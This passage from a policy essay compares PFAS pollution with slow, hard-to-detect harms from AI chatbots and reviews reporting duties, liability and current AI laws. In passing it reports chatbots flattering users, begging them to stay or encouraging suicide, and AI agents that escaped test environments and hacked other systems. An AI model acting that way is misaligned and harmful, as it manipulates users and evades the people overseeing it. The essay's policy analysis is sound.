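Neither model fits a slow harm well, because both treat the absence of bad news as evidence of safety. Scientists outside the companies saw almost no evidence of harm from PFAS for fifty years, but that gave them little reason to think the chemicals were safe. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster is obvious as soon as it happens. If people noticed only half of such disasters, 20 years without a reported disaster would reduce the chance of danger from 20 percent to about 15 percent, instead of 8 percent. Gans's case for faster adoption also weakens when harms are slow, because early users would not notice anything wrong.

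Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning. They also allow for side effects that become visible only after a certain time, however widely people use the technology. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company can scale up in each period. The regulator raises the cap as reassuring evidence arrives and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Companies face no penalty for scaling up more slowly than the cap allows.

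They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or how far its interests differ from the public's. A company that chooses to go slower than the cap has usually learned something worrying, so the regulator has no reason to push it to go faster. The policy is also the only one with this guarantee that a regulator would still want to follow later. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), their earlier paper, found that rules without a hard limit could turn out extremely badly if the company was slightly too optimistic.

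The 10 percent trial in the worked example is a simple speed limit. To apply one to AI, a regulator would have to decide what to limit, such as the number of users or the kinds of task, and then check that companies complied. The proof assumes that the regulator can do both and that it learns something in each period, so someone would still have to pay for the research.

### How common are false alarms?

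Opponents of precaution often say that governments have a long record of panicking about harmless things. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested this claim for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They examined the evidence for 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms.

They judged only four to be false alarms, in which the authorities had acted against a harm that later evidence did not confirm: saccharin, food irradiation, a disease of American maize and the swine flu of 1976. In many of the other cases, the risk was real or scientists still disagreed about it. In some, there had been public alarm but no regulation.

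The result is good evidence against the claims of the writers who compiled the lists, since several of their best-known examples turned out to be genuine hazards. But four out of 88 is not the rate at which precautionary rules go wrong, because Hansen and Tickner did not take a random sample of such rules. Their review can't show how many unnecessary rules nobody has complained about. The four also exclude unresolved cases, some of which may prove to be false alarms. Hansen and Tickner both favour precaution and later worked on the study of early warnings about PFAS, so someone with other views might have classified some cases differently.

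Historical lists will tend to contain too few false alarms. If a government bans a product early, people stop using it and researchers lose interest, so proof that it was safe may never appear. A mistaken approval of a widely used product is more likely to come to light eventually, as happened with PFAS. The lists also record only whether a harm was real, and a rule against a real but very small harm can still do more damage than it prevents.

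The swine flu case shows that acting on a false alarm can do damage. After an outbreak at an army base, the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it. Given what officials knew about the influenza of 1918, the decision to prepare was defensible. But they could have made the vaccine and stored it, then decided whether to vaccinate people if the disease began to spread.

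### The costs of precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that a strong precautionary principle, which tells governments to act against any possible harm, forbids every option. Banning a drug may harm the patients it would have cured, and allowing it may harm others. The principle seems to give an answer only because people notice some of these risks and overlook the rest.

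The benefits that people miss because of a regulatory delay can be as thinly spread and hard to trace as the harms that regulation is meant to prevent. Medical AI is an example. In the trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma by 8 percentage points. In a country that performs a million colonoscopies a year, a one-year delay could leave adenomas undetected in about 80,000 patients. Most adenomas never become cancer, but some do. Those patients would not know that the delay had harmed them, just as people who drank a little PFOA could not tell whether it had made them ill.

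Precaution can also cause permanent losses. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too, for example when a company buys equipment that it can't use for anything else. If a town builds a treatment plant to remove a chemical that later proves harmless, it can't get the money back. The expectation of stricter rules can also discourage innovation. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after an extension of product liability became possible.

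None of this defeats the argument from option value, which includes benefits as well as harms. In the worked example, waiting is still the better choice even though it gives up the first period's benefit of 10. Sunstein himself accepts that it can be worth giving something up to keep options open when a loss might be catastrophic or irreversible. He objects to precaution that considers only the harms. A regulator can meet that objection by making even rough estimates of the product's benefits, the chance of harm and the length of the delay.

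The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He thought governments could rarely predict which dangers would matter, so they would waste money on the wrong ones. In his view, societies become safer by trying things, making mistakes and getting richer, because wealth gives them the means to cope with surprises. He called this strategy resilience and contrasted it with anticipation, which means trying to prevent harm. He accepted that anticipation is better when people can predict a danger with confidence.

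Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument about AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to be transformative but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how quickly its effects arrive. They describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence and want governments to reform institutions. Such reform has a practical advantage over restrictions because better hospitals and courts would help with many harms, including some unrelated to AI.

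But resilience depends on someone noticing the mistake. Trial and error works well when an error does quick, visible harm, as it did on Tennant's farm. Communities with PFAS in their drinking water were exposed for decades and knew almost nothing about the harm. By the time they could respond, Europe had a problem that even €200 billion a year could not solve. So for slow harms, measurement has to come first. Some forms of resilience, though, such as teaching children to write without AI, work even if nobody knows there is a harm. These are a mild kind of precaution, and both camps should be able to support them.

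### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2025, AI researchers argued over how much evidence a government should need before it regulates. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that a high standard of evidence can become an excuse for doing nothing. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies had called for more research to delay regulation. The paper argued that AI policy was especially vulnerable to this tactic because AI companies control much of the evidence and some effects on society are hard to measure.

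Casper and his colleagues proposed 15 goals for regulation, mainly aimed at producing and sharing evidence. A government might, for instance, require companies to document their models, report serious incidents and let outsiders examine their systems. The researchers argued that governments don't need proof of harm to adopt such rules, since the rules are meant to find out whether there is harm.

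Opponents of SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on advanced AI, said that it addressed speculative dangers and would slow useful research. Bommasani and colleagues took a more moderate position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, July 2025). They wanted evidence to guide policy, partly because rules based on guesses can burden companies without making anyone safer. But they also said that policy should help produce that evidence, for example by protecting independent researchers who test AI systems.

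The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest, since both recommend that governments require more openness from AI companies now. Better information raises the value of waiting from 0 to 7 in the worked example, and a reporting rule usually costs far less than a ban. The papers disagree mainly about what to do while researchers look for proof. Casper and his colleagues worry more about harm that continues during that time, while their opponents worry more about rules that turn out to be useless.

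The PFAS record supports Casper and his colleagues on the danger of leaving evidence with the companies. It also suggests that collecting evidence is not enough, since the EPA had DuPont's notices about GenX for more than a decade before it limited the chemical in drinking water. A rule that requires companies to report harm would work better if it also specified in advance which findings would lead regulators to impose or lift a restriction.

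## Which rules for AI would follow from the PFAS experience, and which exist?

American law already required companies to report evidence of substantial risk when DuPont found PFOA in a baby's blood in 1981, but the company kept the result to itself for twenty years. The reporting rule was clearly not enough on its own. Other failures added to the damage. Companies sold PFAS untested, regulators restricted them one at a time, water suppliers did not test widely until 2013, and people who had not caused the pollution paid much of the clean-up bill.

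These failures suggest five kinds of rule for AI: a duty to report, evidence before release, rules for whole classes of product, monitoring after release, and a way to make companies pay for damage. Several laws on advanced AI now exist, and the US Congress is considering three more. Most of them define harm as a sudden event, so a harm that builds up over years could go unreported even if every company obeyed the law.

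### A duty to report, and protection for employees

A reporting duty for AI would cover what a developer learns about its product's effects on people, whether from trials, usage data or complaints. If the duty began only after an injury, it would miss slow harms, which often have no identifiable victims. It should begin with a finding, as the duty under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act does. But under section 8(e), the company's own staff judge whether a finding is serious.

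A regulator could leave less to judgement by setting a numerical reporting threshold in advance. For example, a company might have to report any randomised comparison of more than 1,000 users in which one version of a chatbot made people at least 0.05 standard deviations lonelier than another did. The company would also register each study before starting it, so that the regulator could ask about missing results.

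Reporting a finding costs a company little, but a regulator needs staff to read the reports and the power to act on them, as the GenX notices showed. New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI, will charge large developers to fund its oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The simplest way for a company to evade a duty to report harms is not to measure them. A company that never measures loneliness, for example, has nothing to report about it, so a duty to report works much better alongside a duty to measure. A company that does measure it could still try to evade the duty by asking its lawyers to commission the research and then claiming that the results are confidential legal advice.

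Employees can fill some of the gap. People at 3M knew in the 1970s that PFOS was in the public's blood, and the public might have learned this sooner if a law had protected employees who reported it. Such a law would forbid retaliation, override confidentiality agreements and require only a reasonable belief that there is a danger. It could also offer a reward, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does when it pays people who report financial misconduct 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. A company can still keep any one employee from learning everything it knows. Hansen, for example, tested blood for 3M without knowing about the monkey studies.

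California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects some whistleblowers. "Frontier" means the largest and most advanced models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says the act covers people who disclose violations of the law, or dangers to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". It protects only employees whose job is to address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who found that a chatbot was slowly making teenagers dependent on it would probably have to rely on another law for protection.

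Whistleblower protection elsewhere is patchy. MultiState notes that the final RAISE Act omits it, and so did the version of the federal FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The European Union extends its general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of its AI Act. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would suit slow harms better because it would also protect people who report substantial dangers to public health when no law has been broken.

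### Evidence before release

In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but it can usually sell a chatbot without showing either. In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026) proposes approval before sale and a power to recall products already in use for AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a friend or partner.

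The brief describes three kinds of harm from AI companions. Some have encouraged suicide or engaged children in sexual conversations. Many are designed to keep people talking, for instance by flattering them or begging them not to leave. Companions may also stop children from learning to get on with other people, and adults may lose social skills. Before launch, a company would need to show that its product has adequate safeguards, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships.

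American regulators currently treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Bernstein would also regulate software that affects health, whatever its maker intended. That would be a large change, and it would prevent a company from avoiding regulation by calling a product entertainment when people use it for emotional support.

Approval applies only to new products, so the brief treats recall as the more urgent tool. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, but companies cooperate partly because regulators can force them to. A chatbot recall could work like the remote updates that carmakers use to repair software faults. The company would switch off or change the harmful feature, and users would not have to return anything. The company could restore the product once it was safe.

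Bernstein argues that proposals usually called bans are really recalls. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would keep minors away from chatbots that simulate human relationships but let them use one that answers questions about a phone plan. A developer could redesign its product and offer it to minors again. But unlike an ordinary recall, which follows a finding that a particular product is defective, these bills would exclude a whole category without examining each product.

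The evidence for the proposal is strongest where a conversation log shows a chatbot encouraging someone to hurt themselves. It is weaker for the claim that AI companions are worsening loneliness, which relies largely on correlations. Randomised trials in adults have found mixed and mostly small effects, and they provide little evidence about children, who are the brief's main concern and may be more vulnerable.

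It would also be hard to prove that an AI companion does not displace human relationships. A regulator might ask a company to rule out an increase in loneliness of more than 0.05 standard deviations. If the true effect were zero, a trial would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of ruling that out. At $100 a participant, recruitment would cost about $1.3 million. A large company could easily afford this, but a short trial would still miss slower effects.

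A regulator could therefore apply a speed limit like Koh and Sanguanmoo's, letting an AI companion reach more users as longer-term results arrived. The company would pay for the trials. It might try to avoid them by calling its companion a general assistant. The distinction is already blurred because ChatGPT and Snapchat's chatbot have companion features. The company could also get approval for one version and then change it. Bernstein suggests that competition drove OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT's safeguards on suicide, and gives this as a reason to keep checking products after approval.

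Companies might also move abroad. The brief proposes making Apple and Google remove unapproved AI companions from their American app stores, or stopping payment companies from serving them. People could still reach a foreign website, but far fewer would.

### Rules for classes of product

When manufacturers replaced PFOA with GenX, regulators had to start over. AI companies release new models every few months, so a rule that named specific models would soon be out of date. A rule could instead cover every product with a certain use or feature, such as software that ranks job applicants or chatbots that act as if they need their users.

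Such a rule would apply to any product with the feature, so a regulator would not need to prove that each product causes harm. A company that wanted an exemption would have to justify it at its own expense, for example by showing that an AI companion helps isolated elderly people. The drawback is that a class rule also covers harmless products. Fluoropolymer makers make this complaint about the proposed European ban on PFAS.

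A New York bill, S9051, lists features it would ban from AI companions for minors, including emotional appeals and storing personal information about the user. Companies know what such a list forbids, but they can work around it. For example, a chatbot that may not beg a child to stay could instead reward the child for talking every day. Bills in Virginia and North Carolina take a broader approach, which Bernstein calls a duty of loyalty. They would bar companies from putting engagement ahead of users' welfare or fostering emotional dependence. This approach leaves fewer loopholes, but a company may not know whether it has complied until a court decides.

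Laws on frontier AI already regulate by class, but they define the classes by the computing power used in training and the developer's size. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York has also switched to a revenue test for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

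Those tests make sense for the risk that a very capable model helps someone build a weapon, but they are poorly suited to slow harms, which depend more on how many people use a product and what they use it for. A companion app with 20 million users could run on a small, cheap model and earn far less than $500 million. The number of users would be a better threshold for slow harms.

### Monitoring after release

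The EPA learned little about PFAS in drinking water until it ordered suppliers to test for them. An equivalent for AI would be an annual survey of a random sample of a product's users and a comparison group. The regulator would choose what to measure, an independent body would run the survey and the company would pay. It should take place on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has complained. The requirement could apply once a product has, for example, a million regular users.

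A company's own records would help detect harm. Bernstein suggests requiring companies to report adverse effects and how long people spend with an AI companion. Schools should probably also report the effects of AI tutors that act as companions to pupils, because a tutor's developer can see how many questions a pupil asked, but only the school knows how the pupil did in an exam taken without the tutor.

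Monitoring could miss harms, depending on what was measured and how the results were reported. The EPA's high reporting threshold for PFOA made some contaminated towns look clean. An AI company could get a similar result by averaging over all its users, because a serious effect on 2 percent of them would barely change the average. It could also measure satisfaction instead of dependence. A regulator should therefore set the measures and ask for separate results for heavy users and children.

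A few existing rules come close to this. From July 2027, California's law on companion chatbots will require operators to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. These figures will reflect acute distress but not loneliness. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to monitor performance throughout a system's life. Such monitoring is well suited to detecting small biases, because a company could discover a one-point gap only by pooling many applications. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

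### Lawsuits, insurance and funds

Bilott's lawsuits did more than any regulator to reveal what DuPont knew about PFOA. In a lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, and employees may have to answer questions under oath. Documents from an AI company could include the results of internal experiments that no law requires it to publish.

Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) describes the cases. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and aided suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. More than a dozen private suits make related claims. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific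 protections".

Most of these allegations concern visible harm. A family can point to a death and to the conversation that preceded it, much as Tennant could point to his cattle. Someone who became slightly lonelier over five years would struggle to show an injury that a court recognises, and even more to show that a chatbot caused it.

A simple calculation shows how difficult this is. Take the earlier example of an AI product that raises the yearly rate of depression from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. Among users who become depressed, the share whose depression is due to the product is

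(2.2 − 2.0) / 2.2 = 9 percent.

Each of these users would fail to meet the usual civil standard of "more likely than not", because the chance that the product caused their case is 9 percent. Yet among 100 million users, the product would cause 200,000 cases a year. In general, a plaintiff with only this kind of statistical evidence must show that the product at least doubles the risk.

A state that sues a company for deceiving consumers can often win penalties without proving that the deception injured any particular person. If OpenAI's own research contradicted its public statements, a state could seek penalties this way even when the harm is slow. The method fails if the company never did the research or never claimed that its product was safe.

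Courts have sometimes adapted the rules for slow injuries. In 1980 the California Supreme Court considered the case of women who had developed cancer because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. The women could not identify which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover damages from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. A similar rule might help people who have used several chatbots. DuPont's settlement with the residents near its Teflon plant provided up to $235 million for medical monitoring, which helps people before they fall ill.

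The EU has gone further by statute. Its new product liability directive covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a defect caused the injury if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the link is likely. People with injuries that are slow to appear have up to 25 years to sue, instead of the usual 10. But the directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so a lonely person without a diagnosis could not claim. In the United States, a House Democrat circulated a draft in October 2026 that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

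Liability works only if the company can still pay when the harm is found. In 2015 DuPont moved its Teflon business, along with much of its liability for PFAS, into a new company, Chemours. An AI start-up might close before the harm is discovered. A government could require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to charge more for risky designs. But insurers struggle to price a harm that nobody has measured, and they can withdraw cover when a policy is due for renewal. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

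A compensation fund avoids both problems by collecting the money in advance. The United States taxes certain vaccines 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, and puts the money in a fund that compensates people the vaccines injure. Claimants do not need to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. In the depression example, suppose treatment costs $10,000 a person. A fund could pay 9 percent of that, about $900, to each of the 2.2 million users who became depressed. This would cost about $2 billion a year, the same as treating the product's 200,000 extra cases. Spread across the product's 100 million users, it would be $20 each.

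Companies could under-report their users to reduce the levy. The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the real figure to use instead of 9 percent. A fund could start with a small levy that pays for the monitoring, and compensate people only after researchers established a harm. If they found none, the government could end the levy.

### How current laws define harm

SB 53, in force since January 2026, succeeded SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed. As AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains, it puts into law the advice of a state working group that favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must also assess the catastrophic risks from using their models internally and send the state summaries, according to the digest published by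 CalMatters.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The 200,000 cases of depression in the example would be 4,000 times the threshold for injuries, but they would not count because they do not arise from a single incident.

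According to Brookings, companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that lawmakers narrowed some categories of incident to those "that actually result in harm". DuPont relied on much the same distinction to defend its silence about the 1981 result. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about 18 hours of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

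New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses a similar definition of catastrophic risk. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, contrasts it with most state AI laws, which focus on bias, discrimination or deception. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to IRMI, but they cannot sue under the act. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has become the third state with such a law.

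Supporters of these laws see them as a start. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies choose how to manage their risks and disclose their reasons, while government bodies check their claims. This is a good remedy for the withholding of evidence that occurred with PFAS, and California could extend it to slow harms by adding a second definition that covers injuries from repeated use. As written, the act will mostly produce evidence about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

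The EU's AI Act has the broadest wording. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risk", which includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health" and on society as a whole. Widespread dependence on chatbots could count as such an effect. But the risk must also be specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", so a company could argue that dependence doesn't qualify because much weaker chatbots cause it too.

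These providers must also report a serious incident, which the act defines as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health or certain other damage. Including "indirectly" broadens the definition, but someone must still connect the harm to an incident or a malfunction, so an AI companion that works as its maker intended might never cause a reportable incident.

The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, names four risks that companies that sign it must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest to a slow harm, since a model could shift the beliefs of a large population a little at a time. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but they are the first to judge which ones matter.

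Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover (about 11 days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The Commission has focused first on sudden events. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

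The three main bills in the US Congress would go further than the state laws. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before use.

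Whether the bills would cover slow harms depends on what the regulator chose to test, and their sponsors are mostly worried about other harms. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says that the SAFE AI Act's emergency power would apply to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Slow harms would not meet that standard, even if they were serious, because they are not immediate.

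The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That would help a company whose systems an AI agent had hacked, but probably not a user who became dependent on a chatbot, since the user is not a third party. The regulator could limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, but limiting how fast its number of users grows would be more useful against slow harms, because it would leave time to study the early users. Most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months.

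| Law or bill | Words that matter | Would a slow harm count? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "arising from a single incident" | No |
| RAISE Act | Similar definition to SB 53 | No |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health" | Possibly, if it stems from a model's advanced capabilities |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | "directly or indirectly leads to" | Only if someone can trace it to an incident |
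| SAFE AI Act, emergency power | "a serious and immediate danger" | No |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Only if the approval tests look for it |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | "catastrophic risk" | Unlikely |

A more modest House bill from June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). It resembles section 8(e) more than the state laws do, because companies would have to report what a model can do before the model hurts anyone. But a chatbot's effect on its users over several years is not a capability in the usual sense.

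### Burden, free speech and capture

The rules on slow harm could burden small companies most. A trial that costs $1.3 million is a minor expense for OpenAI but could bankrupt a start-up. The usual solution is to exempt small developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act scaled its duties to a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). For slow harms, an exemption based on the number of users would make more sense, because an app with 5,000 users cannot harm many people and is too small for a trial of that size anyway. Companies with similar products could also share the cost of one study.

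Bernstein answers the general complaint about paperwork by saying that companies already collect this information for advertising and for training their models. That is true of the time people spend in an app, but much less so of their friendships or their ability to write without help, which somebody would have to measure separately. Monitoring would cost money, though not much per user for a popular product.

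Free speech is a harder problem in the United States, because chatbots produce text and the First Amendment limits how far the government can regulate what people say and read. Bernstein argues that the rules would apply to design features, and notes that courts have so far declined to treat the output of AI companions as protected speech. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for how they designed their products in a case about a young user's addiction. These are early decisions by trial courts, and higher courts may disagree.

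The argument works well for reminders to take a break but less well for flattery, because a rule against excessive praise partly restricts what a chatbot may say. Reporting duties are legally safer, but in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate certain kinds of content. A duty to report measured effects on health would be easier to defend, since a company would report facts and would not have to take a position on controversial speech.

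Critics also worry that large AI companies will shape the rules to suit themselves, which political scientists call regulatory capture. In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. The bill would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Those thresholds resemble SB 53's, so a national law based on them could also leave out slow harms.

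Companies can also shape strict rules, or their enforcement, to suit themselves. An established company with a large legal department may welcome a licensing system that keeps new competitors out. Outside evaluators may be lenient with a company that chooses and pays them, and government evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to share its views. A regulator could reduce these risks by assigning the evaluators itself, paying them from a levy on the whole industry and publishing their results. Letting states pass stronger laws would also help, because a company would then have to win over more than one government.

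Leaving AI companies unregulated does not prevent capture, because they would decide what to measure and what to publish, as 3M and DuPont did. Of the rules discussed here, a yearly survey with published results is probably the hardest for a company to use to its advantage, because it gives established companies little protection from competitors and outsiders can check the figures.

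## Where does the comparison between PFAS and AI break down?

The history of PFAS can guide rules for AI only where AI shares the features that caused the problems with PFAS. The two differ in almost every way, but which differences matter depends on the lesson someone wants to draw.

### What makes an analogy sound

When we argue from analogy, we take two things that are alike in some respects and conclude that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. Counting similarities is a poor way to judge such an argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes stricter tests. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse required a causal link between the shared features and the further one, and no known difference in anything essential. For example, scientists once modeled the flow of heat on the flow of fluids. In Hesse's view,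 the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow. Paul Bartha later also required a clear connection in the known case and no critical difference in the new one, but in his version what counts as critical depends on the conclusion.

People conclude from PFAS that a harm can go unrecognised for decades and may then be impossible to undo, but the delay and the permanence have different causes. Recognition came late because the effects were slow, thinly spread and easy to confuse with ordinary illness, and because manufacturers withheld their studies. Few of these reasons are specific to chemicals. The contamination lasts because of the carbon–fluorine bond, which has no equivalent in software, so anyone who expects AI's harms to be permanent needs evidence from outside chemistry.

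Even a good analogy may show only that an idea is worth testing. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, suggested that pointed metal would attract lightning too, and called for an experiment to find out.

Comparisons can influence policy before anyone has tested them. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…*, published by the Institute for Law & AI in 2023, surveys 55 analogies for AI, including one that treats it as a toxin that pollutes society. Maas describes how metaphors can affect what engineers build, which effects researchers study, which problems governments take up, which remedies they consider and how courts apply the law. Comparisons with asbestos influenced the early debate about nanotechnology. The effect has limits, however. In a 2011 experiment, most people favoured tough policing whether they read about crime as a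 "beast" or a "virus", although support was higher among those who read "beast". Maas advises asking what a metaphor leaves out, and "toxin" leaves out the reasons people use AI.

*Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, goes further, arguing that modern AI is a fundamentally new concept and that people understand it too little to make confident predictions or analogies. This is a good objection to forecasting AI's future from the history of PFAS. It is much weaker against the statistical part of the comparison, because a study needs the same number of people to detect a rise in depression from 2.0 to 2.2 percent whether the cause is a chemical or a chatbot.

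### Molecules stay the same and models change

A molecule of PFOA made in 1951 is identical to one made in 2001, so the C8 Science Panel could draw on fifty years of exposure to a single substance. AI models don't stay the same for nearly that long. OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026 (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*), about four months after releasing them.

Language models are often replaced before research evaluating them is published. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. Among those published in 2026 whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97 percent appeared after the successor's release. Faster peer review would help only a little, because about four in five of the overtaken journal articles had already been overtaken when the journal received them. *The widening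 evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that, by mid-2026, the newest model family named in a medical study was on average about 18 months old.

Bogen writes in Elicitation that one weakness of her own analogy with radiation is that the physics of radiation is stable, whereas a minor tweak can change how safe a model is. Keeman and Keeman (2026) give an example in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They put three OpenAI models through the same 14 emotional conversations and had an automated system score the replies out of ten. Empathy hardly differed between the models. The newest, GPT-5-mini, was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding harmful advice (9.28 against 9.70). Part of this may be due to size, since GPT-5-mini is a small model. Still, someone who relied on GPT-4o's scores would have underestimated how well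 GPT-5-mini recognises a crisis and overestimated how well it avoids harmful advice.

Iacono (2026) argues in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* that a model's score or ranking may change with the next release, while findings about learning, trust or institutions often last longer. In the Turkish school trial, for example, students seem to have learned less because the chatbot did their practice for them, and a better chatbot would probably do it more efficiently. Health researchers are also used to treatments that vary. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) point out in *Authors' Reply* that the interventions in a review are rarely identical across studies.

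Despite this difference, the case for regulating whole classes of product, which rests on substitutions such as GenX, still holds and is stronger for AI. Researchers should likewise study features that recur from one model to the next, such as flattery. They also need to record exactly which model they tested. Only 7 of the 40 works in Iacono's sample did so, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that about half of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general.

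Because AI models are easy to change, developers can undo a harmful update, whereas 3M could not remove the PFOS already in people's blood. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after finding that it had made the model too flattering.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

A company that runs a model on its own servers can end everyone's exposure to it in a day. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from most users twice, though the first withdrawal didn't last.

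According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed the old model. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice (Wu, 2026). By then, only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) calculated in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this was perhaps 100,000 people.

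The removal took 190 days instead of one because customers objected. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of why people objected than of how many did.

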